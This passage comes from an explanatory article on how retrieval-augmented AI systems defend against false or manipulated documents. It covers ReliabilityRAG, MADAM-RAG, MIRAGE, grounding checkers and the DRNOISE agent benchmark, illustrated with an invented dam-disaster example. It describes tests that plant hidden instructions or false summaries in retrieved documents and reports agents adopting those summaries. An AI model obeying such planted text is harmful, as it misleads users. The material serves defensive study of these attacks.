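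Counting only independent sources can also weaken support for the true account. The historian who wrote A probably relied on the inquest record, so a strict count would merge A and B too, leaving a one-to-one tie on every disputed question. A historian would break the tie by asking which document is closer to the event, but a vote doesn't take that into account.

### The largest group that agrees

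Other methods compare the documents again for each question, without a history of how reliable each source has been. RobustRAG, a system from 2024, has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers, so a bad passage can spoil only one of them. According to *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025), it combines them by a majority vote over keywords or over the probabilities of each next word. Both methods lose much of what the passages contained. When GPT-4o-mini wrote biographies with no manipulated documents, RobustRAG scored 61.2 out of 100 and an ordinary system scored 81.0.

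Shen and colleagues' own system, ReliabilityRAG, uses the separate answers only to decide which documents to drop:

1. Ask the model to answer the question from each document alone, and remove the documents for which it answers "I don't know".
2. Have an NLI model compare every pair of answers. If it puts the probability of a contradiction at 0.5 or more, draw a line between the two documents.
3. Find the largest group of documents with no lines between them, which mathematicians call a maximum independent set.
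4. If several groups are equally large, choose the one with the higher-ranked documents.
5. Give the model the full text of that group and ask the question again.

Finding the largest group means testing every possible combination of documents. Twenty documents have about a million combinations, which a computer can test in milliseconds, but the number doubles with each added document. For larger sets, the researchers draw 20 small random samples, favouring higher-ranked documents, and compare the answers from the samples.

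They tested the system with GPT-4o-mini and ten documents, placing hidden instructions in the top-ranked one.

| Method | Questions, clean | Questions, one bad document | Biographies, clean | Biographies, one bad document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 66.6% | 31.2% | 81.0 | 65.6 |
| RobustRAG | 60.4% | 57.6% | 61.2 | 60.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 80.1 | 77.9 |

ReliabilityRAG lost almost no performance on clean documents, and it lost much less than the ordinary system when one document contained hidden instructions. Hidden instructions are a different problem from false historical claims, though Shen and colleagues report similar trends for documents with false statements.

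They also prove a guarantee. Suppose that *k′* of *k* documents are bad and *m* are honest. Let *ε₁* be the chance that the NLI model sees a contradiction between two honest answers where there is none, and *ε₂* the chance that it misses one between an honest answer and a bad one. The guarantee needs

$$k'\le\frac{k}{5},\qquad \varepsilon_1<\frac{\mu}{m},\qquad \varepsilon_2<\frac{(1-\mu)m-1}{(1+\delta)\,e\,m}$$

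where *μ* is a constant below ½, *δ* is a small positive constant and *e* is about 2.718. When *k* is large enough, the chance that a bad document gets into the chosen group then shrinks exponentially as *k* grows. With a perfect NLI model, it is enough that fewer than half the documents are bad.

The limit on false contradictions is the hard condition to meet. With eight honest documents, two bad ones and *μ* = ¼, the NLI model can miss up to about 23% of real contradictions and still meet the conditions, but it can wrongly report one between honest answers only about 3% of the time. With 40 honest documents, the second limit falls below 1.25%, whatever the value of *μ*. The NLI model that Shen and colleagues used is right about 91% of the time on a standard test. Only some of its errors are false contradictions, so the condition may still hold, but there is little reason to assume that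 it does.

The proof also assumes that bad answers contradict honest ones and that at most a fifth of the documents are bad. Shen and colleagues argue that search engines have spent decades making it hard to push many manipulated pages into the top results. That argument concerns deliberate manipulation, but a false story can also spread because people like and repost it.

Three of the five documents in the Orlav index are false. The largest group without a contradiction is C, D and E, so ReliabilityRAG would remove the history and the inquest record (A and B) and answer from the blog and its copies. Without E, the groups would tie at two documents each, and the result would depend on the ranking. Ranking by similarity puts the blog first and would keep C and D, while ranking by type of source would keep A and B.

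### One agent per document

A method that keeps only one consistent group of documents can discard correct answers when a question has several. For example, if the question is when Michael Jordan was born, an NLI model could label the birth years of two people with that name a contradiction. Wang and colleagues, who posed that question, designed MADAM-RAG to keep both answers.

The system gives each document to a separate copy of the language model, called an agent, which answers from that document alone. Another copy, the aggregator, reads all the answers and writes a joint answer with an explanation. In the next round, each agent receives the joint answer and either keeps or revises its own. The debate ends when no agent changes its answer, or after three rounds. An agent whose document gives 1956 for the professor can keep its answer once the joint answer explains that the other agents'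 answers are about the basketball player. The false date of 1998 can't be explained by a difference in identity, so the aggregator should drop it.

The researchers built RAMDocs, a test set of 500 ambiguous questions. On average, a question has 2.2 valid answers and 5.5 documents, of which 3.8 support a valid answer. The rest contain misinformation or have little to do with the question. A response counts as correct only if it includes every valid answer and no false one, which is stricter than the exact-match scoring used in earlier experiments.

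| Model | RAMDocs: one prompt | RAMDocs: MADAM-RAG | FaithEval: one prompt | FaithEval: MADAM-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.6% | 34.4% | 27.3% | 43.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 20.6% | 26.4% | 38.5% | 57.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.0% | 28.0% | 21.0% | 38.5% |

"One prompt" means that the model read all the documents together. The debate added 16 to 19 points on FaithEval, where the documents conflict but each question has only one right answer. On RAMDocs it added 2 to 6 points, and about two-thirds or more of the answers were still wrong or incomplete.

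The debate did help answers with little support. In a set of 200 questions with two valid answers each, only one document supported one of the answers. As the number of documents supporting the other answer rose from one to three, accuracy with one prompt fell by up to 8%, while MADAM-RAG's accuracy changed less. False documents lowered accuracy more. Increasing their number from one to three cut accuracy with one prompt by 46%, and MADAM-RAG's accuracy also fell, though it stayed higher.

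On the Orlav question, three agents would defend the denial and two would defend the account of the disaster, and the aggregator could not learn from the debate that the three had read the same story. The aggregator might also report both accounts, as it does with the two Michael Jordans.

### Linking single claims

Documents often agree on most points and conflict on one, so some systems compare claims instead of whole documents. Niu, Wang and colleagues (2026) split documents into single claims and settle conflicts in a graph before the model writes. In two other systems, the results depend heavily on what the system does after it finds a conflict.

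Liu, Shang and Zhang (2025), in *TruthfulRAG*, look for conflicts between the documents and the model's parametric knowledge. Like ReliableRAG, their system turns the retrieved text into triples. It joins them into a knowledge graph and picks out the paths through the graph that bear on the question. It then measures how each path changes the model's uncertainty, using entropy:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

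Here *pᵢ* is the probability that the model gives to the *i*-th possible next token, and the system averages the entropy *H* over the tokens of the answer. The entropy is 1 bit when the model is split evenly between two tokens, 0.47 bits when it is split 90 to 10, and 0 when it is certain. When a path raises the entropy by more than a set threshold, the researchers infer that the path conflicts with what the model learned in training.

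TruthfulRAG then keeps the conflicting paths and drops the others. This assumes that the document is right and the model is out of date, which is sensible for recent events. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current news, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 67.3% with ordinary retrieval to 85.0% with TruthfulRAG.

The assumption does harm when the document is false. Liu and colleagues illustrate the method with a passage that places the Mexican city of Nuevo Laredo in the state of Sinaloa. The passage made GPT-4o-mini less certain, so the system kept it, and the model answered "Sinaloa". The paper presents this answer as accurate, but the city is in Tamaulipas. If a model had learned about the Orlav disaster in training, the same filter would tend to keep the blog's denial and discard the inquest record, because the record would agree with what the model had learned.

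Eletter, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, treat conflict as a warning. Their system, MIRAGE, splits 20 retrieved passages into sentences and treats each sentence as a claim. It pairs up claims from different passages if they share enough words, and an NLI model judges whether the claims in each pair support or contradict each other. It also runs extra searches for the most relevant claims, adding words such as "myth" and "correction", to look for evidence against them. Each claim then gets a score:

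$$s(c)=\log\big(1+n(c)\big)+0.5\,\text{trust}(c)+0.3\,\tilde{r}(c)$$

Here *n* is the number of claims that support it, *trust* is a rating for the type of website (from 0.20 for forums to 0.90 for Wikipedia), and *r̃* is the passage's similarity to the question divided by the highest similarity found. MIRAGE adds up the scores and the strengths of the supporting links, subtracts the strengths of the contradictions, and removes claims one at a time as long as the total rises.

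The model answers from the remaining claims alone if they come from at least two websites and at most 98% of the links between them are contradictions. Otherwise, it answers from what it learned in training and is prompted to be open about uncertainty.

The researchers tested MIRAGE on 766 requests for long answers. GPT-4o-mini rewrote real web passages to contain errors, such as moving the International Criminal Court from The Hague to Geneva, and it also wrote the answers. The scores below, out of 100, are higher for answers with many claims that a separate web search supports. Each score is an average over the four sets of requests.

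| Method | Half the passages false | All the passages false |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | 75.9 | 75.9 |
| Ordinary RAG | 53.9 | 39.9 |
| RobustRAG | 49.8 | 29.2 |
| MADAM-RAG | 61.9 | 39.7 |
| Astute RAG (compares passages with the model's memory) | 70.2 | 64.9 |
| MIRAGE | 83.4 | 78.0 |

RobustRAG did worse than no defence, which is unsurprising because its majority vote needs mostly accurate passages. All ten rival defences that Eletter and colleagues tried scored lower on average than a model with no documents. MIRAGE beat that baseline even when every passage was false. Its gate blocked all of these sets of passages, and Eletter and colleagues attributed the small gain to the more cautious prompt.

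The gate is less useful where the model has little stored information. For biographies, GPT-4o-mini scored 84.5 with clean documents and 59.0 without documents, and MIRAGE scored 61.9 when all the passages were false. The model would have almost no stored information about the Orlav dam, so the best result would be a reply of "I don't know."

The test also made false passages easy to catch, because GPT-4o-mini altered each one separately and they tended to contradict one another. The model was also told to leave out web addresses, and MIRAGE labels every passage without an address as coming from the same "unknown" website. If the rewritten passages lost their addresses, the gate would have blocked them for coming from one site, which wouldn't happen with real false pages. This might explain why accuracy with fully false passages fell most, from 78.0 to 57.3, when the researchers removed the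 rule about two websites.

Eletter and colleagues acknowledge that MIRAGE may rate a falsehood as trustworthy if several sources repeat it. In the Orlav example, suppose the history is on a university site and the inquest on a government site (both rated 0.80), the blog and the AI-written page are on commercial sites (0.50), and the user post is on a forum (0.20).

| Claim from | Supporting claims | Website rating | Relative similarity | Score |
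|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, history | 1 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 1.35 |
| B, inquest | 1 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 1.33 |
| C, blog | 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.65 |
| D, user post | 2 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 1.49 |
| E, AI-written page | 2 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 1.64 |

Even the forum post outscores the inquest record. If every link has a strength of 0.9, the total for all five claims is 5.66. Removing the inquest raises it to 6.13, and removing the history as well raises it to 7.48. The remaining three claims don't contradict one another and come from three websites, so they pass the gate. The model then receives the denial as a list of verified claims.

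The word filter makes this more likely. It links two claims only if at least 62% of the words in the shorter one also appear in the other. Copies usually meet that test, but a modern historian and a 1957 clerk might describe the same disaster in different words. In that case, A and B would not even count as supporting each other.

### Recognising copies

All these methods would do better on Orlav if they could tell that D and E came from C. The simplest way to detect copying is to cut each text into overlapping runs of, say, five words and count how many runs two texts share. A user post pasted from the blog would share nearly all of them. An AI-written page that retells the story in new words might share almost none, and rewording a page now takes almost no effort.

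Comparing meanings can catch reworded copies. *SeCon-RAG* (2025) filters out false documents whose vectors cluster closely together, and also compares documents with verified ones. But independent accounts of one event have similar meanings, so a filter strict enough to merge the blog with a reworded copy might also merge the accounts of two witnesses who saw the same dam fail. There may also be no verified documents about a small valley in 1957 to compare with.

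Agreement on an unlikely detail, such as the same misspelling of an engineer's name, is better evidence of copying than agreement on correct answers, because independent writers rarely make the same error. If three independent sources are each right 90% of the time and seldom make the same mistake, the chance that all three agree is about 0.9³, or 73%, on one question and about 4% on all ten. The perfect agreement among C, D and E would therefore look suspicious, but three excellent sources or ten easy questions would produce the same pattern.

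Publication dates and links can also show who copied whom, if pages include them and the dates are accurate. None of the systems here uses them this way. MIRAGE's rule about two websites comes closest to testing independence, but a single story reposted on two sites passes it.

A system can also err by treating independent reports as copies. It should count a news agency's report once, even if many newspapers print it. But if a newspaper quoted the agency and also sent its own reporter, merging its article with the agency's report would discard independent evidence.

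### What the comparisons cost

Reading documents separately multiplies the work. The table shows the work required for one question, with ten documents or sources for every method except MIRAGE, which uses 20 passages.

| Method | Calls to the language model | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 1 | none |
| RA-RAG | about 7 | answers to the check questions from every source, in advance |
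| ReliabilityRAG | 11 | up to 45 NLI comparisons |
| MADAM-RAG | up to 33 | none |
| MIRAGE | 1 | about 80 to 150 NLI comparisons |

RA-RAG asks the most reliable sources first and stops when four have given an answer, so it needs only seven calls for ten sources. With 1,000 sources it made 8.7 calls on average, and its accuracy was 76.8%, compared with 78.0% when all of them were asked. Preparation takes more calls, since putting 200 check questions to ten sources requires 2,000, and a developer has to repeat them as sources change.

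MIRAGE costs little to run because a small NLI model on the developer's own computer compares the documents. TruthfulRAG took 35 to 45 seconds per question with GPT-4o-mini, while ordinary retrieval took less than one. That delay could be acceptable for a research assistant, but hardly for a search page.

Reading documents separately also reduces accuracy when a question needs facts from two of them. If one document names the engineer who built the Orlav dam and another records the engineer's trial, neither alone can answer what happened to the dam's builder. The model may answer "I don't know" for each, and ReliabilityRAG would then remove both before making any comparison. Hwang and colleagues tested only questions that a single document can answer, and suggest splitting harder questions into parts.

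### The source that stands alone

Sometimes the only correct document disagrees with all the others. ReliabilityRAG removes that document unless the others also contradict one another. MIRAGE's gate rejects a set of claims from a single website, even if the website belongs to the archive that holds the record. MADAM-RAG gives the document its own agent, so the correct account is more likely to appear in the answer, perhaps as one version among several.

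RA-RAG can let a lone source win, as it did with *Shameless*, if the source has a high weight from other questions. But an archive often holds records that nobody else has. When only one source answers a check question, its answer wins by default and counts as a match, so an archive and a website full of invented events would both look perfectly reliable on that question.

Newly published records are a hard case for any method that relies on agreement among sources. Suppose the government had sealed the Orlav inquest for sixty years while newspapers and reference books repeated the official story of a harmless release. Once published, the inquest would contradict nearly every older page on the subject, and a vote among sources would go against it until enough historians had written about it.

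## Checking a stated answer against the underlying records

The most common check compares a finished answer with the text it cites. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all sell tools for this, but the tools can't detect whether the cited text is true. A search agent can go further and look for the records behind a claim before it answers. *DRNOISE*, a test from July 2026, measured how often agents do this when one page contains a ready-made wrong answer.

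### Splitting an answer into claims

A grounding check breaks an answer into single claims and compares each one with the retrieved text. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its version with a company's free-trial policy. The retrieved policy offers a 14-day trial only to new users who have verified their identity, and they can request one seven-day extension. The answer being checked makes five claims: the policy applies to all users, they need no verification, the trial lasts 14 days, verified new users can extend it once by seven days, and the trial includes priority email support.

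The check has four steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims that make sense alone. It works from the answer only, so the wording of the source can't influence the claims.
2. Software cuts the source into short, overlapping stretches. A model judges whether each stretch supports a claim, contradicts it or contains nothing on it. One contradiction outweighs any support.
3. The model judges each claim again with the whole source in front of it, using the earlier result only as a hint about where to look. The claim about the extension passes only at this step, because the evidence for it is spread over several sentences.
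4. The answer fails if the source contradicts any claim or doesn't support it.

In the example, the policy contradicts the first two claims and contains nothing about email support, so the answer fails.

Yu and colleagues tested the method on 408 answers. Of the answers it flagged, 84.5% contained a contradicted or unsupported claim, and it flagged 71.8% of all such answers. Its F1 was 0.776, compared with 0.424 for the best rival. People also miss these errors. When the researchers relabelled a larger set of answers by hand, they found 1.68 times as many faulty answers as the original annotators had, so older scores for such detectors may be unreliable.

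*The Semantic Illusion* (2025) gives a simpler version that needs only an NLI model:

$$S=1-\min_{j}\,\max_{d}\,P(\text{entails}\mid d,r_j)$$

For each sentence *rⱼ* of the answer, the software finds the document *d* most likely to support it. The sentence with the weakest support sets the score *S*, and a high score means the answer is probably not grounded.

Suppose the model receives only the Orlav blog and its two copies, and falsely answers that the operators released water in 1957 and nobody died. If the blog supports the two parts with probabilities of 0.97 and 0.95, the score is 0.05 and the answer passes. If the model instead correctly answers, from what it learned in training, that the dam failed and killed hundreds, none of the three documents supports the answer. The highest probability might then be 0.02, which gives a score of 0.98, and the answer fails.

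Both results follow from the definition of grounding. Yu and colleagues treat the retrieved text as the only authority and count a true statement as a fault if the text doesn't support it. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) uses a language model as the judge, with a prompt that forbids outside knowledge and tells it to reject any added detail, "even a plausible one". These rules make sense for a company's subscription terms, where the documents settle the question. On the open web, a grounding check catches errors that the answering model adds but misses errors already in the page.

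### What commercial tools do with a failed answer

Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a tool that treats each sentence of an answer as one claim. In less than half a second, it gives the whole answer a support score from 0 to 1. Google's example is an answer about the film *Titanic*, checked against two short texts. The sentence "It starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet" gets no citation because half of it is wrong, and the answer's score drops to 0.54. A developer can set a threshold and withhold answers that score below it.

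Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a similar filter. According to AWS's *GuardrailContextualGroundingFilter*, a developer can have the filter replace a failed answer with a fixed message or only record the failure. AWS defines a grounded response as one that is factually correct "based on the information provided in the reference source".

Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* describes a tool that can also rewrite the answer. In one example, the answer dates the Battle of Hastings to 1065 and the source to 1066, so the tool changes the answer to 1066. If the answer said 1066 and the source 1065, the tool would replace the correct date with the wrong one. Microsoft advises developers who work with historical content to check their sources against trusted academic or historical databases, which the tool doesn't do.

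The formula above also fails when sources conflict. It needs only one supporting document, so if the Orlav history and the blog are both in the prompt and support different answers, it would pass either one. *Small Encoders Can Rival Large Decoders in Detecting Groundedness* (2025) warns that its detector may let contradictory documents through in this way. *eTracer* (2026) partly addresses the problem by showing the reader the sentences that contradict each statement as well as those that support it. A reader who saw the inquest's findings beside the claim that nobody died would at least know the claim was disputed.

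Most grounding checks also give every source the same weight. *GSAR* (2026) criticises earlier methods for treating a claim backed by a verified value the same as one backed by general knowledge. In the Orlav case, these checks would give the inquest no more weight than the blog.

Google Cloud's tool can partly account for who made a claim. If a developer attaches an author to each text, the tool gives a lower score to a sentence that credits the wrong author. For example, given a text by Wikipedia about Toronto, it rates "Wikipedia cites that Toronto is the capital of Ontario" as grounded and the same statement credited to the Government of Ontario as less grounded. This could catch an answer that attributes the blog's claim to the inquest.

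A check can also compare a claim with a summary when the reader assumes it used the original. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) compared a system that cited passages from research papers with one that cited wiki pages a language model had compiled from those papers. If a wiki page misreported a paper, a claim could still match the page, and the check would miss the error. The first results favoured the wiki, with 40.2% of its cited claims supported, compared with 18.9% for the other system. The researchers then found that the judge had received shortened evidence for 128 of the other system's 132 cited claims and for none of the wiki's. With the full evidence, the wiki had the lower share of supported claims.

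### Self-RAG and Corrective RAG

*Self-RAG* (Asai, Wu and colleagues, 2023) builds checks into the process of answering. It trains Llama 2 to insert markers as it writes. The markers record whether the model should search, whether a retrieved passage is relevant, whether the passage supports the sentence just written (fully, partly or not at all), and how useful the answer is on a scale from 1 to 5. The model writes a candidate sentence from each passage, and the system keeps those with the best markers.

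The smaller version, with 7 billion parameters, scored 66.9% for citation precision, which measures whether the cited text supports what the model wrote. Ordinary Llama 2 of the same size scored 2.9% with the same kind of retrieval. The method depends on its special training. In *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Yan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran it with an ordinary Llama 2 model, and it answered 29.0% of questions about little-known people and things correctly, compared with 50.5% for plain retrieval. The support marker also shows only whether the passage backs the answer, so "nobody died" would count as fully supported by the Orlav blog.

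Yan and colleagues' Corrective RAG checks the retrieved documents before the model writes its answer. A small model scores each document's relevance to the question. If at least one scores above an upper threshold, the system labels the retrieval "correct" and keeps the most useful parts. If all of them score below a lower threshold, it discards them and searches the web, preferring sites such as Wikipedia. Otherwise, it uses both the documents and web results. Accuracy on the same questions rose from 50.5% to 54.9%.

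The scorer's label "correct" means relevant, because Yan and colleagues trained it to recognise passages from the right Wikipedia article rather than true passages. Yalavarthi (2026), in *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, rebuilt the system with freely available parts and got a similar gain, from 51.4% to 54.4%. He then examined nine cases closely and found that the scorer mostly matched names. For a question about Henry Feilden's occupation, the word "Henry" raised the score of Feilden's own article and lowered the score of a text about cells. On questions about people's religion, the scorer's most common label was "correct", but only 5.0% of the answers were right. The Orlav blog names the dam and the year, so Corrective RAG would probably accept it without searching further.

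### One false summary among the records

A grounding check compares an answer only with its source, but a system can also check the steps an agent took to reach it. In *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026), agents looked up values in electronics datasheets, and some of their wrong answers were exact copies from the wrong datasheet. Comparing answers with the cited text caught none of 50 faulty runs. Software that searched the logs for skipped steps, such as a missing cross-check, caught all 50 and wrongly flagged none of 207 other runs. The researchers caution that this result doesn't apply to their working product, which uses a different detector. Such software also can't tell whether a cross-check was done well.

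*DRNOISE* tests whether agents cross-check records well. The researchers wrote 100 tasks of ten kinds, such as picking a company, finding a date or adding up costs. One question asks which supplier both held a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. The answer is Brindle Components, but no document states it. An agent has to find the directory that gives Brindle's code as V-73, the list of certificate expiry dates, and the scheduled and actual arrival times, and combine them. A second chain of records, from accounts payable and the factory gate, leads to the same answer.

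Each model attempted every task twice. The second attempt included one added document that stated a wrong answer directly. For the supplier question, it was a short review in a trade publication naming Orison Fabrication as the company that met both conditions. All the true records stayed available. The agents could take up to 100 rounds, and each search returned extracts from five documents. The table shows averages over three runs.

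| Model | Correct without the false summary | Correct with it | Share of previously correct answers that changed to the false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

Qwen3-32B solved too few tasks without the summary for its small drop in accuracy to be very informative. The other four models could do the work but mostly stopped once a page contained an answer. The agent software made some difference but did not remove the problem, since accuracy still fell from 70.0% to 22.0% with a different research agent built on GPT-5.4.

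In all 100 tasks that included the false summary, GPT-5.4 also retrieved at least one true record. But its average number of searches fell from 7.1 to 4.5, and the number of tasks in which it found a complete chain of records fell from 45 to 16. In Shah and Ozgur's invented webs, by contrast, a false article hardly changed the number of searches. This may be because the answers there appeared in single articles, while in *DRNOISE* a ready-made answer saves the agent several steps.

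The researchers show with a simple model why stopping early does so much harm. Suppose that an agent needs *m* more searches to refute the summary, and that before each one it may stop, with probability *s*, and repeat the summary's answer. Then

$$P(\text{false answer})=1-(1-s)^m$$

If *s* is 0.2 and *m* is 4, the agent gives the false answer 59% of the time, even if it makes no mistakes without the summary and always answers correctly once it has the evidence. Allowing it more searches doesn't help, because it stops before using them. The researchers did not estimate *s* for real models.

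Search agents also stop too early even when nobody has added a false document. Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, studied small agents on seven sets of questions. The basic model, Qwen2.5 7B, answered without ever finding clear and sufficient evidence in 63.1% of its runs. The figure was 35.3% for versions trained to search by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. But the training also raised the share of runs in which the agents found good evidence and gave no answer, from 3.0% to 8.5%.

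Early stopping doesn't explain every failure in *DRNOISE*. The paper examines three of GPT-5.4's failed runs. In one, the model stopped after two searches, before it had found anything that could settle the question. In another, about April deliveries, it searched nine times, compared with five when the false summary was absent. By the seventh search it had records showing that Palisade Coatings met every condition and that a shipment from Rook Machining, due at 11:30, had arrived at 12:06. It still answered Rook Machining, the name in the false summary. The three runs were chosen by hand, so they can't show how common each kind of failure is.

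### Remedies tried on GPT-5.4

The researchers compared several remedies against a single run in which GPT-5.4 solved 81 tasks without the false summary and 12 with it. The table's last column shows how many of those 81 tasks ended in the false answer, except in the bottom row, which covers all 100 tasks.

| What the researchers changed | Correct, of 100 | Ended in the false answer |
|---|---|---|
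| Nothing | 12 | 84.0% |
| General instruction to verify | 28 | 69.1% |
| Instruction to check summaries against records | 67 | 19.8% |
| Instruction to cite at least two records | 64 | 21.0% |
| One chain of records replaced by a true report that states the answer | 63 | 35.8% |
| All the records supplied at once, with no searching | 91 | 8.0% |

The general instruction was to make sure that the documents supported the answer and to keep searching after the first plausible one. It helped a little. It may not have helped more because the false summary does support the false answer, so a model could check that its documents supported the answer and still be wrong.

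The next two instructions worked much better because they described the problem. In one, the researchers warned the model that some documents might be summaries that state an answer directly, and told it to trust the records if the two conflicted. In the other, they required at least two independent records behind every answer. But they wrote both knowing that the false document would be a summary, and they present the results as evidence that the model can recover, not as a fair test of a defence. A developer who doesn't know what form the next false document will take should expect a result between 28 and 67. Pradhan and Goley's checklist, which named the exact statistical flaws to look for, has the same limitation.

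Zhang and colleagues added documents that were accurate but answered slightly different questions. When they told agents to check that their evidence met every condition in the original question, the agents gave fewer wrong answers based on those documents, but still gave some.

The bottom row of the table shows how well GPT-5.4 judges evidence when it doesn't have to find it. With every record in the prompt, it solved all 100 tasks without the false summary and 91 with it. When it had to search for the records, it switched from the right answer to the false one on 68 tasks. It failed only 9 tasks when given every record and the false summary, so it must have solved at least 59 of those 68 once it had all the evidence. The main task for developers is therefore to get the agent to collect that evidence. The true report also helped a great deal, which suggests that a correct history with a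 plainly stated conclusion can protect an answer better than raw files.

### The apparent authority of the false summary

The researchers also presented the same false claim as three kinds of document. GPT-5.4 adopted it in 54.3% of the 81 tasks when it came from an anonymous forum post, 84.0% when it came from a trade publication's review and 82.7% when it came from an official audit report. The trade review was therefore about as persuasive as the audit. The claim was somewhat hedged in the forum post, so the lower rate there may be due as much to the wording as to the source.

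The apparent source made a difference, as it did in Zhu and colleagues' test. But the agent still repeated an anonymous forum post more than half of the time, even with access to true records, so it gave far too little weight to the source.

### When a record is wrong

The instructions that worked best in *DRNOISE* tell the model to believe records over summaries. In the test this is always right, because the researchers made all the records true and all the added summaries false. With historical sources, a record can be false and a later summary correct. The government's 1957 communiqué on the Orlav dam is a record from the time and the peer-reviewed history is a later summary, so an agent that followed the instruction literally could believe the communiqué's denial over the historian's account. The requirement to cite two records would not prevent this if a ministry had also filed an internal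 memo repeating the communiqué.

An agent could instead look for records kept for purposes other than defending the dam, such as lists of burials, hospital admissions or compensation payments. As with the chains in *DRNOISE*, no single record would state that the dam killed hundreds, but together they would show it.

Finding every record is hard, though. On the ten tasks that required adding up costs from scattered ledgers, GPT-5.4 got none right in one run even without the false summary, and Gemini 3.5 Flash got nine. GPT-5.4 solved all ten when it was given the records, so it had failed because it missed some entries. A death toll compiled from burial registers could go wrong in the same way, because a missing register would lower the total without any sign of an error.

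Refuting a false claim can take much less evidence than establishing the true one. The researchers point out that an agent needs a complete list of March shipments to show that a supplier delivered all of them on time, but only one late delivery to show that it didn't. Similarly, an agent would need nearly all the registers to establish how many people died at Orlav, but only one reliable record of a death in the flood to reject the claim that nobody died.

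## Matching claims to published fact-checks

Searching for scattered records is slow, and sometimes a professional fact-checker has already done it. Organisations such as PolitiFact in the United States investigate a claim, publish the evidence and give a verdict. If an AI system recognises a claim that they have checked, it can use their work. Researchers call this claim matching.

### From a claim to a verdict

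Claim matching takes four steps:

1. Software picks out the statements worth checking from a question, a web page or a finished answer.
2. A retriever searches a database of fact-checks for similar claims, by wording or by meaning.
3. A language model or a person decides whether any of the retrieved fact-checks covers the claim.
4. The system attaches a link to the fact-check, or it applies the verdict itself, for example by leaving a false claim out of its answer.

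In the first step, a statement qualifies only if evidence could refute it. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) rate this in *VEX-Bench* from 1, for pure opinion, to 5, for text dense with specific assertions. "Nobody died at Orlav in 1957" is checkable, while "the ministry behaved honourably" mostly isn't. Fact-checkers also weigh how much harm a claim could do, because they can't check everything.

The third step requires more than a shared subject between the claim and the fact-check. If a fact-checker has rated "Nobody died at Orlav in 1957" false, the verdict also covers "The Orlav flood killed no one", but not "No engineer died at Orlav", which could be true. A wrong match does limited harm when the system only attaches a link, because the reader can see that the fact-check is about something else. The reader can't notice the error if the system applies the verdict without showing the fact-check.

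### How well matching works

*SemEval-2025 Task 7* (Peng, Moro and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 31 teams matched social media posts to fact-checks. In one track, which covered ten languages, each post and its fact-checks were in the same language. In the other, the languages could differ, and the systems searched 272,447 fact-checked claims. A system succeeded on a post if a correct fact-check was among its first ten suggestions.

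| System | Same language | Across languages |
|---|---|---|
| Best entry | 96.0% | 85.9% |
| Keyword search (BM25) on English translations | 81.2% | 60.3% |

These scores are high, but every post in the test had a matching fact-check, so the competition did not test what a system does when there is none. Someone also still has to choose among the ten suggestions.

The size of the database also affects the scores. It held 145,287 fact-checked claims in English and 583 in Thai. The winning system succeeded on 91.6% of the English posts and 99.5% of the Thai ones, probably because 583 claims are much easier to search. Peng and colleagues conclude that systems did worse on Polish and Turkish, which were missing from the training examples, but the winner scored lowest on English out of all ten languages. In the cross-lingual track, 44% of the pairs linked a Hindi post to an English fact-check,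 so the 85.9% score is weak evidence of performance on most other language combinations.

Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection*, tested the next step, in which a model decides whether a retrieved fact-check is relevant. They retrieved the most similar fact-checks for posts in 20 languages and had people label 16,000 pairs, of which 16% were relevant. The best of seven models reached an F1 above 80%. Scores fell by about 4.5% on average when the post and the fact-check were in different languages, and were also lower for Slavic languages, Hungarian and Burmese. Translating the texts into English generally helped.

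Because most retrieved fact-checks are irrelevant, even a small error rate produces many wrong matches. Suppose a model accepts 90% of the relevant fact-checks and rejects 90% of the irrelevant ones (both rates are invented). Of 100 retrieved fact-checks, it would accept about 14 of the 16 relevant ones and about 8 of the 84 irrelevant ones, so more than a third of its matches would be wrong.

People don't fully agree on what counts as a match. The annotators' agreement was 0.60 before the labelling and 0.62 after it, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect. Some of the models' apparent errors may therefore be reasonable judgements.

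In *Multilingual vs Crosslingual Retrieval of Fact-Checked Claims*, Ramponi, Rovera and colleagues (2025) got their best results by having a language model rerank the retrieved claims. They also found that matching claims across languages behaves differently from matching them within each of many languages, so a method tuned for one may not suit the other.

*When Claims Evolve* (2025) describes how people make small edits to a false claim as they pass it on. The same fact-check still applies, but the embedding models that retrieve fact-checks can miss it after such edits.

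### ClaimReview

Software that searches fact-checks needs to find the claim and the verdict in each article. Publishers can mark both with ClaimReview, a standard set of labels added to a page's code. According to Google's *Fact check (ClaimReview) structured data*, this markup allowed search results for a claim to include a short version of the fact-check.

Google introduced a fact-check label in Google News in October 2016 and extended it to search results worldwide in 2017, as Exploring the Problem Space's *A Short History of Online Fact-Checking* recounts. In search results, the label showed who had made the claim, who had checked it and how accurate it was. Google also used the label's markup, ClaimReview, in Images and YouTube, according to an Indicator article reposted in beSpacific's *Google Ends Support For ClaimReview*. Peng and colleagues paired posts with fact-checks using ClaimReview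 links and the warnings that Facebook and Instagram attached to posts.

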